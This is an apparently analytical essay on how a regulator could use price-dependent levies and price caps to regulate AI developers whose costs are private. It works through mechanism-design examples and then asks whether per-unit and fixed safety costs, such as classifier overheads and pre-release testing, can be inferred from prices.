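This rule follows from Wei and Zou's condition, which they do not state in terms of pass-through. It holds for uniformly distributed costs over any range, provided the highest-cost developer in the market just breaks even. The table applies the rule to five demand curves.

| Demand | Pass-through | Regulators that gain from a levy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 | All |
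| Exponential (each extra dollar on the price cuts sales by the same percentage) | 1 | Those with α below 1 |
| Constant elasticity, η = 5 | 1.25 | Those with α below 0.75 |
| Constant elasticity, η = 3 | 1.5 | Those with α below 0.5 |
| Constant elasticity, η = 2 | 2 | None |

If the density is not constant, the threshold becomes 2 − α minus the markup times f′(c)/f(c), where f′ is the slope of the density. So a regulator that thinks high costs are more likely than low ones needs less pass-through to justify charging no levy, and one that thinks low costs are more likely needs more.

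Wei and Zou describe markets where no levy is best as ones with relatively inelastic demand, meaning that buyers respond little to price. That fits the constant-elasticity curves, whose pass-through is higher when η is lower. But a linear demand curve has a pass-through of 1/2 however steep it is. As Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, explain, a monopolist's pass-through depends on how demand curves. An unregulated developer sets its markup p − c equal to μ(p), the quantity it sells divided by the rate at which sales fall as the price rises. If cost goes up by a dollar, the price goes up by ρ and μ by μ′(p) × ρ, so

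ρ = 1/(1 − μ′(p))

With linear demand, raising the price by a dollar lowers μ by a dollar, so ρ is 1/2. With constant elasticity, μ is p/η, so ρ is η/(η − 1). To apply the test, a regulator has to know how buyers' price sensitivity changes as the price rises, which is harder to estimate than their sensitivity at today's price.

Weyl and Fabinger's analysis also gives a test for a flat levy, which charges the same amount per unit at every price. For each dollar a small flat levy raises, the monopolist loses a dollar and buyers lose ρ dollars through the higher price. Their combined loss exceeds the revenue because the monopolist was already selling too little. If the regulator gives the revenue to buyers, it gains 1 − ρ − α per dollar raised, so a flat levy helps only if ρ is below 1 − α. With linear demand, this requires the welfare weight α to be below 1/2. A levy that varies with the price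 can help at any weight, and with uniform costs the pass-through ρ can be up to a full dollar higher than under a flat levy. A flat charge per token, judged only by its effects on buyers and the developer, would have to meet the stricter test.

### A regulator that can only ban prices

Amador and Bagwell's regulator can't tax or subsidise the developer and can only decide which prices it may charge. Economists call this a delegation problem, in which a principal has to rely on a better-informed agent with different aims and can control it only by limiting the decisions it may take. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) worked out the best set of permitted decisions for a principal that can't commit to payments that depend on the agent's decisions, and applied the result to a monopolist with private information.

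Alonso and Matouschek's monopolist must keep producing even at a loss. When the developer can't leave, the best price cap is the one that suits the developers it constrains on average, so it lies below the highest possible cost. In the dollar example, with every cost between $2 and $4 equally likely and α = 1, the best cap is $3, and a developer with a cost of $3.50 loses 50 cents on each unit. If the developer can leave, the best cap is $4. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, also find that for linear demand and any cost distribution with a single peak, a price cap is optimal and is higher when the developer can leave.

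Amador and Bagwell also let the developer leave, and allow for a fixed cost and many more demand curves. They look for conditions under which the regulator can do no better than a single price cap. The regulator could instead ban a middle range of prices and permit those on either side. Some developers that would have charged a price in that range would then cut their prices to the bottom of it, but others, with higher costs, would raise theirs to the top. If high costs are at least as likely as low ones, the second group counts for at least as much as the first. A cap is then optimal, provided that consumer surplus does not curve upward too strongly with quantity. For linear demand, this condition is demanding, because the density of costs must not fall anywhere and must rise if α is below 1.

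A cap can still drive out high-cost developers. Amador and Bagwell show that the best cap doesn't if the density never falls and each extra unit adds no more to consumer surplus than the one before. The second condition amounts to a pass-through of at least 1. The best cap is then the price at which a developer with the highest possible cost just breaks even. If that developer would also only break even without regulation, the cap constrains nobody and has the same effect as no regulation.

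A regulator that can tax should therefore intervene in more cases than one that can only ban prices. It can reproduce any hard price cap with a prohibitive levy, so it can help wherever a cap can, and sometimes where no cap can. Suppose costs are uniformly distributed, a developer with the highest cost just breaks even, and α is 1/4. A regulator that can only ban prices should do nothing once pass-through reaches 1, but a regulator with a levy should intervene until it reaches 1.75. If demand has a constant elasticity of 3, pass-through is 1.5, so only the regulator with a levy can improve on the market.

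Linear demand with uniform costs and α = 1 gives another such case. Suppose the regulator bans prices above 0.8. Developers with costs above 0.8 leave, which lowers expected welfare by 0.001. Those with costs between 0.6 and 0.8 cut their prices to 0.8, which raises expected welfare by 0.001. The two effects cancel for any cap between 0.5 and 1, and Amador and Bagwell note that such a regulator is indifferent between driving some developers out and keeping them all. They find that with a fixed cost, the best cap can drive out some high-cost developers and leave all the rest charging the same price.

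A levy does better than the ban because it can slightly reduce the sales of many high-cost developers instead of driving a few out of business. With linear demand, society loses (1 − c)/2 from the first unit that a developer stops selling and 1 − c from the last, which would have gone to the buyer who values the product most. The average loss per unit is therefore 50% higher when a developer is driven out than when its sales fall slightly. A regulator with only a ban has to accept that higher loss for every developer it drives out, but a levy can make high prices less attractive while most of the developers that charge them stay in business.

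## Setting the levy schedule

The $2 levy in the two-type example worked because the developer paid it at a price of $4 but not at $3.17. Suppose the regulator still bans prices above $4 but charges the $2 on every unit, whatever the price. A low-cost developer that posts $4 sells 4 million units and makes $8 million. If it posts $3.17, buyers now pay $5.17, and it makes about $5.7 million. It therefore posts $4, as a high-cost developer does, and the regulator cannot tell the two apart.

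### Why a flat charge does not screen

A developer that pays a flat charge of t on each unit keeps b − t when its buyers pay b. Its profit is

(b − t − c) × D(b)

which is what an untaxed developer with a cost of c + t would earn. A flat charge therefore has the same effect as an equal rise in every type's cost. As the textbook chapter *15.3 Effect of Taxes* shows, the monopolist responds by raising the buyer's price and selling less.

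In the example with demand P(q) = 1 − q, no fixed cost, and every unit cost c between 0 and 1 equally likely, a levy of t per unit raises the buyer's price from (1 + c)/2 to (1 + c + t)/2. The increase is t/2 whatever the developer's cost, so the levy gives no developer a reason to charge less, and the price differences between developers with different costs stay the same.

A flat charge can still raise money. For a regulator with α = 0, the best flat charge in this example is 0.2 per unit, which by calculation raises expected welfare from 0.042 to 0.053. But buyers' surplus falls by half, to 0.021, and the welfare gain comes entirely from the 0.032 of revenue.

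A fixed fee for the right to operate does not change prices. In *Regulating a Monopolist through Capacity Control*, where the regulator controls how much capacity a firm installs, Zou (2026) finds that a common entry fee affects which types enter but not how those types compare the capacities on offer. In the pricing example, the best fee at α = 0 is about 0.082. It raises expected welfare to 0.069, but developers with costs above 0.43 leave, and the rest still charge the monopoly price.

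A levy that rises with the price changes what the developer charges. If the levy goes up by 50 cents for every dollar the developer adds to its own price, buyers face an increase of $1.50. The developer then loses more sales than it would without the levy, so its most profitable markup is smaller.

### The progressive price cap

Wei and Zou call a levy schedule a progressive price cap if it has three features. The developer pays no levy at prices up to a benchmark, p̂. Above p̂, it pays a per-unit levy that rises with the price. Buyers still buy at some prices above p̂, so the developer can exceed the benchmark if it is willing to pay the levy.

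In one of their illustrations, the benchmark is 0.5 and the levy is half of any excess. With the demand curve above, a developer that posts a price p above 0.5 sells 1.25 − 1.5p units. Each further price increase reduces its sales by one and a half times as much as it would without the levy, and sales reach zero at a price of 5/6 instead of 1. A hard price cap at 0.5 is the extreme case, with a levy of 0.5 on every unit priced above 0.5.

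Their second proposition gives conditions under which a progressive price cap is the best of all possible levies. No intervention must fail the test for being optimal, and in addition:

- the density f of the cost distribution never rises with cost and is log-concave;
- demand is strictly log-concave;
- the fixed cost k is small enough.

A function is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upward. For demand, strict log-concavity means each extra dollar of price cuts sales by a larger percentage than the dollar before. By Weyl and Fabinger's formula, this is equivalent to a pass-through below 1, so linear demand qualifies and constant-elasticity demand does not. For the cost distribution, log-concavity rules out a density that drops steeply, then levels off into a long tail of very high costs. Uniform costs satisfy both requirements on the density.

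The conditions work together to make the levy rise with the price. The levy is the gap between what buyers pay and what the developer keeps, so for a developer of type c it equals

(buyer's price − c) − (developer's price − c)

It rises with cost if the first bracket grows and the second shrinks. The first bracket grows because the rule for the buyer's price sets the markup over cost at [(1 − α)F(c) + Λ(c)]/f(c). A higher cost raises the numerator and, if the density f never rises, cannot raise the denominator, so the markup grows. The second bracket, the developer's profit per unit before fixed costs, shrinks because log-concavity makes total profit fall faster than sales as cost rises.

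A fixed cost, k, works against this. A developer that sells half a unit can recover k by charging 2k per unit, but one that sells a tenth of a unit must charge 10k. High-cost developers sell less, so a large fixed cost can make the developer's margin rise with its cost, which may lower the levy that fits under the buyer's price. Wei and Zou prove that a safe range of fixed costs exists but give no general formula for its upper limit.

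The condition on the density also guarantees a single cost level below which no developer pays a levy and above which every developer does. Without it, cost ranges with and without a levy might alternate.

A regulator can pass the test for intervening without any guarantee about the shape of its levy. With uniform costs, a demand elasticity of 5 and α = 0, some levy is better than none, but pass-through is 1.25, so the proposition does not apply. A progressive price cap can still be the best policy when the proposition's conditions fail. It is best in one of Wei and Zou's examples, even though costs follow a bell curve centred on 0.5 and the density therefore rises over half the range.

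### Which developers reveal their costs

Under the best schedule, developers fall into at most four groups according to their cost.

**Unregulated pricing.** A developer with a very low cost may want to charge less than the benchmark anyway. It sets its usual monopoly price and pays no levy. This group is often empty. With the linear demand curve above, even a developer with zero cost would charge 0.5, so the group is empty unless the benchmark is above 0.5. The group is not empty in the bell-curve example, where the regulator sets α at 0.1 and most developers price near the benchmark.

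**Pooling at the benchmark.** Developers with somewhat higher costs would like to charge more than p̂, but the extra profit wouldn't cover the levy, so they all charge p̂. The regulator would like those with the lowest costs in this group to charge less, but it can't pay them to do so. It can only exempt them from the levy, and they are already exempt at p̂, so any developer in the group that cut its price further would earn less.

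Developers with costs above a level ĉ find it worthwhile to exceed the benchmark and pay the levy. Each type posts a different price, with higher-cost types posting higher prices.

A developer whose cost is above a cutoff c̄ is **excluded**. It leaves the market because no price that covers its cost would attract buyers who must also pay the levy.

The regulator can therefore work out the exact cost of every developer that pays the levy or prices below the benchmark. It learns only a range of possible costs, up to ĉ, for a developer at the benchmark, and only that the cost is above c̄ for one that leaves.

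Under a hard price cap, developers can't pay a levy to charge more, so every developer the cap constrains either charges the cap or leaves the market. The progressive cap lets a high-cost developer charge more than the benchmark if it pays a levy. This helps the regulator because a low-cost developer would gain less from the same price increase. Both would pay the same levy and lose the same sales, but the low-cost developer earns more on each unit it would no longer sell.

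### Finding the benchmark and the rates

Wei and Zou find the schedule by starting at the top of the cost range and working down.

The derivation starts with a provisional exclusion cutoff, c̄. A developer at the cutoff must just break even, so it sells just enough to recover its fixed cost, or nothing if it has no fixed cost.

The buyer's price for taxed developers comes from the pricing rule that includes the allocative distortion. The multiplier total Λ in that rule grows only where the no-subsidy constraint binds. That constraint does not bind for developers that pay a levy, because the regulator could lower the levy slightly without paying a subsidy. Λ is therefore the same for every taxed developer, and the condition at the cutoff gives its value.

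The quantities then determine the information rents, as they did with subsidies. Dividing the rent and the fixed cost by the quantity gives the developer's margin, and adding its cost gives the price it must post:

p(c) = c + [∫ q(x) dx + k]/q(c), with the integral taken from c to c̄

The levy is the difference between the buyer's price and this price. It shrinks as cost falls from c̄ and reaches zero at ĉ. The benchmark is the price posted at ĉ.

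All of this depends on the cutoff c̄, so the regulator's last step is to calculate expected welfare for each possible cutoff and choose the one that gives the highest. A lower cutoff lets the regulator tax high prices more heavily, which leads low-cost developers to charge less. But more high-cost developers leave, and those that stay sell less.

### The schedule in the linear example

With P(q) = 1 − q, uniform costs and no fixed cost, every step has a simple answer. A developer at the cutoff sells nothing, so its buyer's price is 1. The rule for the buyer's price is (2 − α)c + Λ. Setting this equal to 1 at c̄ gives Λ, and the buyer's price for a taxed developer becomes

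1 − (2 − α)(c̄ − c)

Buyers therefore take (2 − α)(c̄ − c) units. Adding up the output of all higher types gives the developer a profit of (2 − α)(c̄ − c)²/2, which is (c̄ − c)/2 per unit. So a taxed developer posts (c + c̄)/2, halfway between its own cost and the cutoff. In terms of the developer's price, the levy is

τ(p) = (3 − 2α) × (p − p̂), where p̂ = [(4 − 2α)c̄ − 1]/(3 − 2α)

The regulator takes a fixed multiple of the excess over the benchmark. The multiple is 3 when the regulator considers only buyers' welfare and 1 when it also gives profit full weight.

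At α = 0, Wei and Zou show that expected welfare is (4/81)(1 − c̄)²(23c̄ − 5), which is highest at c̄ = 11/23, or 0.478. The benchmark is then 7/23, or 0.304, and the levy is

τ(p) = 3p − 21/23, for prices from 7/23 to 11/23

Developers with costs up to 3/23, or 0.130, pool at the benchmark, and those with costs between 0.130 and 0.478 pay the levy. The remaining 52% of types have higher costs and leave.

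Developers would choose these prices because they maximize profit. At a posted price p, a buyer pays 4p − 21/23 including the levy, so the developer sells 4(11/23 − p) units. Its profit is (p − c) × 4(11/23 − p), which is zero at p = c and at p = 11/23, and highest halfway between them. The regulator can therefore work out the developer's cost by doubling its price and subtracting 11/23. For example, a price of 0.40 implies a cost of about 0.32.

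At α = 1, expected welfare is (1/3)(1 − c̄)(c̄² + 4c̄ − 2), and the best cutoff is √3 − 1, or 0.732. The benchmark is 2√3 − 3, or 0.464, and the levy is

τ(p) = p − (2√3 − 3), for prices from 0.464 to 0.732

Developers with costs up to 0.196 pool, those with costs from 0.196 to 0.732 pay the levy, and the remaining 27% of types leave. This schedule corrects the paper's appendix, which gives the levy as 2p + 3 − 2√3 for prices above 3√3 − 5. That expression is the buyer's price, and the levy is the buyer's price minus the developer's price. The appendix's threshold, 3√3 − 5 ≈ 0.196, is the highest cost in the pool, not the benchmark price.

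For prices above the cutoff, the paper sets an infinite levy. The regulator doesn't need one in this example, because the ordinary levy already brings the buyer's price to 1 at the cutoff. If the regulator continues the levy along the same line, any higher price will attract no buyers.

The levy per unit keeps rising with the price, but the developer's total bill does not. At α = 0 the bill is largest, at about 0.09, for a developer with a cost of 0.304. Developers with higher costs pay more per unit, but they sell so little that their bills shrink towards zero as costs rise. Wei and Zou could have written the policy as a lump sum for each price, but that schedule would generally not be progressive.

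When subsidies were also available, the best schedule in this example was (3 − 2α)p − 1. Ruling out subsidies raises this line without changing its slope. At α = 0 the line rises by only 2/23, so the levy begins at a price of 0.304 instead of 0.333. At α = 1 it rises by 0.536, so the regulator taxes every price above 0.464, whereas with subsidies available it would subsidise every price below 1.

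At α = 1, the levy equalizes markups across all the developers that pay it. Without the levy, buyers pay 0.4 above cost when the developer's cost is 0.2, and 0.2 above cost when it is 0.6. With it, they pay 0.268 above cost in both cases. Once the markups are equal, the regulator gains nothing more by moving output from high-cost developers to low-cost ones. The developers in the pool still have larger markups, up to 0.464 for one with zero cost, but the regulator would need a subsidy to reduce them.

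### What the levy is worth

Wei and Zou give formulas for expected welfare under the levy but no table of values. All the figures below are calculations for the linear example with uniform costs. They count levy revenue as a benefit to buyers.

| | α = 0 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| Best hard price cap | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.125 |
| Best levy, no subsidies | 0.081 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
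| Taxes and subsidies | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.167 |

The entry for the levy at α = 0 is the sum of three parts. The developer is in the pool with probability 3/23, and its buyers then take 16/23 of a unit and get a surplus of (16/23)²/2, or 0.242. This contributes 0.0316 to the average. A taxed developer with cost c sells 2(11/23 − c) units, and buyers' surplus, summed over costs from 3/23 to 11/23, contributes 0.0281. Levy revenue over the same range contributes 0.0210, for a total of 0.0807.

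The levy alone achieves 94% of the improvement that taxes and subsidies together would bring when α = 0, 67% when α = 1/2, and 14% when profit counts as much as buyers' benefit (α = 1).

The levy at α = 1 also redistributes money, although a regulator with that welfare weight does not aim to. It raises buyers' expected benefit, including levy revenue, from 0.042 to 0.067 and cuts the developer's expected profit from 0.083 to 0.064. Wei and Zou observe that a regulator with only taxes behaves as though it strongly wanted to redistribute. It takes money from the developer because it has no other way to encourage lower prices.

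At α = 0, the hard cap comes quite close to the levy but drives out many more developers. If the cap is b and no higher than 1/2, a developer stays with probability b and, if it stays, gives buyers a surplus of (1 − b)²/2. Expected buyer surplus is the product of the two, which is largest at b = 1/3, where it is 2/27. Two-thirds of developer types leave at that cap, compared with 52% under the levy. The levy also has the lower benchmark, 0.304 against 0.333, so the lowest-cost developers charge less under it. Amador and Bagwell's conditions for a cap to be the best possible ban do not cover linear demand with uniform costs when α is below 1, so a more elaborate set of banned prices might come closer to the levy.

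If a regulator with α = 1 keeps the same rate but starts the levy at 0.333 instead of 0.464, expected welfare falls to 0.123, slightly below its level with no levy. The corresponding mistake at α = 0 matters much less. If the levy starts at 0.2 instead of 0.304, expected welfare falls to 0.075, still well above the 0.042 that buyers get without intervention.

### Who pays more

The levy lowers prices for some buyers and raises them for others, depending on the developer's cost. The table gives the buyer's price, which is the developer's price plus the levy.

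| Developer's cost | Buyer's price with no levy | With the levy, α = 0 | With the levy, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.30 + 0 = 0.30 | 0.46 + 0 = 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.39 + 0.25 = 0.64 | 0.52 + 0.05 = 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.44 + 0.40 = 0.84 | 0.57 + 0.10 = 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | Developer leaves | 0.67 + 0.20 = 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Developer leaves | Developer leaves |

Every developer that stays posts a lower price than it would without the levy, but buyers pay less only if the developer's cost is fairly low. In this example, they pay less if the cost is below the benchmark price p̂ and more if it is above. At α = 1, there is a 46% chance that buyers pay less, a 27% chance that they pay more and a 27% chance that they can't buy. At α = 0, the chances are 30%, 17% and 52%.

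Some of the buyers who pay more are still better off if they get the levy revenue back. For example, when α = 0 and a developer's cost is 0.4, its buyers' surplus falls from 0.045 to 0.012, but the levy raises 0.063, so they have 0.076 once the revenue is returned. They are worse off if the government spends the money on something else, and when a developer leaves, there is no revenue to return.

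Among developers, those with high costs bear most of the burden. At α = 1, a developer with zero cost lowers its price from 0.50 to 0.46 and loses about half a percent of its profit, while a developer with a cost of 0.6 loses 78%.

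## Which safety costs a levy on price can detect

When a developer pays the levy, the regulator can work out its unit cost from the posted price. But a safety regulator wants to know specifically how much the developer spends on safety. Some safety costs grow with every unit sold, some come once per model, and some are income the developer gives up by releasing a model late. These costs affect the price in different ways, and most do not affect it at all.

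### Costs that grow with use

Developers have published the most about safeguards that run on every request. Anthropic screens conversations with classifiers, models trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system raised computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's later post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, puts the replacement's overhead at roughly 1% on traffic to its Claude Opus 4 model.

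*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains how the cost came down. The researchers first replaced the original pair of classifiers with a single one that read each answer together with the request behind it. This was harder to fool but cost about 50% more. They then placed a classifier a third of the size in front of a newer version of the large one, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Together with faster software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they screened all traffic with a probe, a tiny classifier that reuses calculations the guarded model has already made, and the total fell to less than a fortieth of the single large classifier's cost. Starting from 23.7%, these steps imply overheads of very roughly 36%, 7% and 0.9%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of a cheap first screen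 to object-detection software from 2001.

Reflection AI reports a similarly small cost for a probe it built to catch people using its Beam model for cyberattacks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) found that the probe reduced the model's output by 0.6% with 64 people using the model at once, not counting the extra graphics processor on which the probe ran. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test, while a second language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Because the cheaper safeguard caught more, even a regulator that learned what a developer spends per unit could not treat the figure as a measure of protection.

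OpenAI's figure is much higher. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that in some recent launches the company devoted as much as 16% of total computing to a model that reasons about whether content breaks its rules. At 16%, the model adds 19% to the computing used for everything else. OpenAI often applies stricter rules and more computing at launch and adjusts them later, so the unit cost of its safeguards can change while the product stays on sale.

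These percentages cover computing but not the staff who investigate what the software flags. The first Anthropic figure is also estimated from prices, which is a problem for a regulator trying to learn costs. The research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), multiplies the number of tokens each classifier would process by the price Anthropic charges customers for a model of that size. The result equals the true share of cost only if Anthropic earns the same percentage margin on large and small models.

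Refusals also add slightly to the unit cost. Anthropic's first system increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The new system refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. If the developer pays to process a refused request and can't bill for it, that rate adds a tenth of a cent to a unit cost of $2. Losing a customer over a mistaken refusal would cost more, but it would reduce demand without changing the unit cost.

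All of these costs belong in c, and the price responds to them. In the dollar example, where buyers take (10 − b) million units a month at a price of b, an unregulated developer passes on half of any increase in unit cost. If a unit costs $2 before safeguards, an overhead of 23.7% raises the price by about 24 cents, while an overhead of 1% raises it by one cent. As developers make their safeguards more efficient, the safeguards become harder to detect from the price.

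### Costs that come once per model, and delay

Before release, a developer tests what a model can do, pays people to attack its safeguards, and protects the model from theft. It also funds the research behind this work. These costs do not depend on how many units it later sells.

Anthropic reports that attacking its new classifiers took over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, but it doesn't report the cost. At an assumed $300 an hour, the time would cost about $500,000. A developer selling 4 million units a month would recover that in a year with about one cent per unit, the same order of magnitude as the per-unit cost of the classifiers themselves. Security and safety research costs are harder to assign to a single model because the work serves several at once. Even a developer that published both budgets would have to choose how to divide them among its models.

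Alfano and colleagues' extra processor is harder to classify. Its cost is fixed from one request to the next, since the developer pays for it whether or not anyone is using the model. But a developer with many more users would need more processors, so over a year the cost behaves like a unit cost. A regulator that sorts safety costs into the two groups has to decide what period to consider.

A developer that delays a model's release by a month loses the profit it would have made, but its accounts do not record that loss as an expense. In the dollar example, a developer with a unit cost of $2 gives up $16 million for each month of delay, before fixed costs. If the product then sells exactly as it would have without the delay, the loss is another fixed cost.

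But rivals may move ahead in the meantime. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own, and that its business would lose to competitors if it did not use AI to speed up its own research. Suppose a delay makes the model look dated, so every buyer will pay $1 less for it. Demand falls to (9 − b) million units, and the developer charges $5.50 instead of $6. A regulator that still assumed the old demand curve would infer a unit cost of $1, mistaking a more cautious developer for one with lower costs. It could catch the mistake by checking sales, which would be 3.5 million units instead of the 4.5 million it expected at that price.

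### Why fixed costs leave no trace in the price

Let the regulator choose any levy schedule τ. A developer deciding between two prices, p and p′, compares

(p − c) × D(p + τ(p)) − k

with

(p′ − c) × D(p′ + τ(p′)) − k

The fixed cost k lowers a developer's profit by the same amount at every price, so it cancels when the profits at two prices are compared. Developers with the same unit cost therefore rank the possible prices in the same order and post the same price, whatever their fixed costs. No levy or subsidy that depends only on the price can change this, whatever the shape of its schedule.

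A fixed cost k affects only a developer's decision to stay in business. R(c) is the most the developer can earn under the schedule before paying k. It stays if R(c) is at least k and leaves otherwise.

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, are each the only supplier in their own market and face the demand curve above. Both have a unit cost of $2, but A spends $3 million a month on fixed safety costs and B spends $9 million. The table shows what they do with no levy and under two levies that rise with the price.

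| | No levy | $1 for each dollar above $4 | $2 for each dollar above $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable price | $6.00 | $4.50 | $3.67 |
| Buyer's price | $6.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Profit before fixed costs | $16.0m | $12.5m | $8.3m |
| A's profit | $13.0m | $9.5m | $5.3m |
| B's profit | $7.0m | $3.5m | B leaves |

Under the first two regimes, the regulator sees the same price and the same sales from A and B. The heavier levy distinguishes them only by making B shut down. The regulator then knows that B's fixed cost is above $8.3 million and that A's is not. But the shutdown removes the developer that spends three times as much on fixed safety costs, along with a product that, under the lighter levy, gave buyers a surplus of $12.5 million a month and raised another $2.5 million in levy revenue.

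Even this crude test works only if B can avoid the cost by leaving. If B has already tested the model when the regulator introduces the levy, it can't recover the money by leaving, so it will stay as long as it earns anything above its unit cost and any fixed costs still to come. B's decision to stay or leave would then be informative only about the cost of testing the next model.

To separate A from B without closing B for good, the regulator would have to offer them different chances of operating, because being in business is the only thing they value differently. Suppose it stops taxing prices and offers a choice between a licence for $5 million a month and a free draw with an even chance of a licence. A would make $8 million with the paid licence and expects $6.5 million from the draw, so it buys the licence. B would make $2 million with the paid licence and expects $3.5 million from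 the draw, so it enters the draw. The regulator can then tell them apart by their choices, but B's buyers are left with nothing half the time. Baron and Myerson's scheme allows such a lottery, but in their solution, as Saglam restates it, the probability of operating is always 0 or 1.

Wei and Zou avoid this difficulty because their regulator knows the fixed cost k, as it does in what Amador and Bagwell call a standard version of the Baron-Myerson model. The assumption suits a power company whose regulator can inspect the plant. It fits an AI developer much less well, because evaluations, security and safety research are among the things a safety regulator most wants to know about. The regulator also needs k to set the levy. If it believes B's fixed cost is $3 million when it is $9 million, it may choose the heavier levy and lose a developer it meant to keep.

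### When one cost predicts the other

The price can reveal a fixed cost if the regulator already knows how fixed and unit costs go together. The original model of Baron and Myerson has this feature. As Saglam sets it out, supplying a quantity q costs

(c₀ + c₁θ) × q + (k₀ + k₁θ)

The regulator knows the four constants, so the one private number, θ, describes the developer completely. Because c₁ and k₁ cannot be negative, a higher θ never lowers either cost.

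Suppose unit cost is $2 + $2θ and monthly fixed cost is $3 million + $6 million × θ, with θ between 0 and 1. An unregulated developer charges $6 + $θ. If it charges $6.50, then θ is 0.5, its unit cost is $3 and its fixed cost is $6 million. Under a progressive price cap, the regulator can make the same calculation for any developer that pays the levy. For developers that charge the benchmark price, it can infer only a range of fixed costs.

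The fixed cost still did not affect the price in this example. The regulator learned the unit cost and looked up the matching fixed cost. If the two costs were actually related in a different way, the developer would post the same $6.50 and the regulator would get the wrong fixed cost with no sign of an error.

Baron and Myerson's pricing rule has the same limitation, even though their regulator can pay subsidies. Their price is

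c₀ + c₁ × [θ + (1 − α) × F(θ)/f(θ)]

where F and f now describe the regulator's beliefs about θ. Neither k₀ nor k₁ appears. (They enter the rule for who may operate and the size of the subsidy.) Set c₁ to zero, so that developers differ only in their fixed costs, and every developer charges c₀. The subsidy formula then gives each one the same payment, equal to the fixed cost of the most expensive developer the regulator lets in. If the unit cost is $2 and the fixed cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $3 million and $9 million, all developers charge $2 and all receive $9 million a month. A keeps $6 million of that as profit, and the regulator still can't tell it from B.

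Without a known relation between unit cost and fixed cost, the regulator has two unknowns. *Monopoly regulation without the Spence-Mirrlees assumption* (Rochet, 2009) extends Baron and Myerson's problem to a firm with both costs unknown and derives an explicit solution. But no solution can avoid the cancellation above if the developer's payments depend only on its price.

### When fixed costs rise as unit costs fall

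A developer's upfront and per-request safety costs may well move in opposite directions. It can spend heavily once on a classifier that is cheap to run, or spend little upfront and pay for expensive monitoring on every request. Anthropic's 1% overhead followed a long programme of redesign and testing, and Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million labelled passages.

In *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, Lewis and Sappington (1989) studied this kind of situation, in which a firm has one reason to exaggerate its private information and another to understate it. Suppose the regulator can pay subsidies, sets the price equal to the unit cost the developer reports, and reimburses the fixed cost associated with that unit cost. The unit cost is either $2 or $4, and a developer with the $2 unit cost has a fixed cost that is higher by Δ.

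As in the first example, that developer gains $12 million on its sales if it claims a unit cost of $4. But that claim also implies the lower fixed cost, so its reimbursement falls by Δ, and it gains nothing from the lie if Δ is at least $12 million. A developer whose unit cost really is $4 could make the opposite claim. It would be over-reimbursed by Δ but lose $2 on each of 8 million units, so it gains nothing if Δ is at most $16 million. When Δ is between $12 million and $16 million, both developers tell the truth and the regulator leaves them no profit, so it avoids the information rent that Baron and Myerson's regulator has to pay.

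Outside that range, one of the two lies becomes attractive again. If Δ is below $12 million, the low-unit-cost developer still gains from exaggerating its unit cost, though less than before, and the regulator raises the high-unit-cost developer's price above its cost in the usual way. If Δ is above $16 million, the high-unit-cost developer is tempted to understate its unit cost to collect a larger reimbursement. The regulator then sets the low-unit-cost developer's price below its cost, so an impostor would have to supply more units at a loss.

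A regulator limited to levies can't use any of this, because the scheme works by reimbursing fixed costs. It can still infer both costs from the price if it knows the relation between them, but the levy may now drive out the wrong developer. Suppose the developer with a unit cost of $2 has a fixed cost of $13 million a month, and the one with a unit cost of $4 has a fixed cost of $1 million, so that Δ is $12 million. With no levy, their monthly profits are $3 million and $8 million respectively. Under the heavier levy in the table, the first developer could earn only $8.3 million before fixed costs, so it leaves. The second stays, posting a price of $4.67, for which its buyers pay $8 including the levy, and makes a profit of about $0.3 million.

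In Wei and Zou's model, all developers have the same fixed cost, so the ones that leave are always those with the highest unit costs. But here the levy drives out the developer that invested in cheap automated safeguards and leaves the one that didn't, which charges a higher price.

### Safeguards, chips and electricity in one number

Even for safeguards that run on every request, a regulator can infer from the price only the total cost of supplying a unit, which also includes chips and electricity and depends heavily on the size of the model. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* in the newsletter capefearadvisors, which cites accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified.

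Go back to A and B, whose unit costs are both $2. Suppose the costs break down like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and other supply costs | $1.98 | $1.68 |
| Safeguards | $0.02 | $0.32 |
| Total unit cost | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Developer A's safeguards add about 1% to its other costs, as Anthropic's do. Developer B's safeguards make up 16% of its total costs, the top of OpenAI's range. B spends sixteen times as much as A on safeguards per unit and three times as much on fixed safety costs, but its model is cheaper to run. Both charge the same price under every levy at which they stay in business.

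The regulator could try to estimate the other costs and subtract them. If it could do so to within 10%, which would be good for an outsider, it would put the cost of A's safeguards between zero and 22 cents, and B's between 15 and 49 cents. The ranges overlap, so it could not be certain that B spends more. For A, the possible error is about ten times the actual cost of the safeguards.

Percentages are also hard to compare between models. A separate classifier that reads the same text costs the same whether it protects a large model or a small one. If it adds 1% to the cost of running the large model, it adds 10% for a model that costs a tenth as much to run, although the protection is identical.

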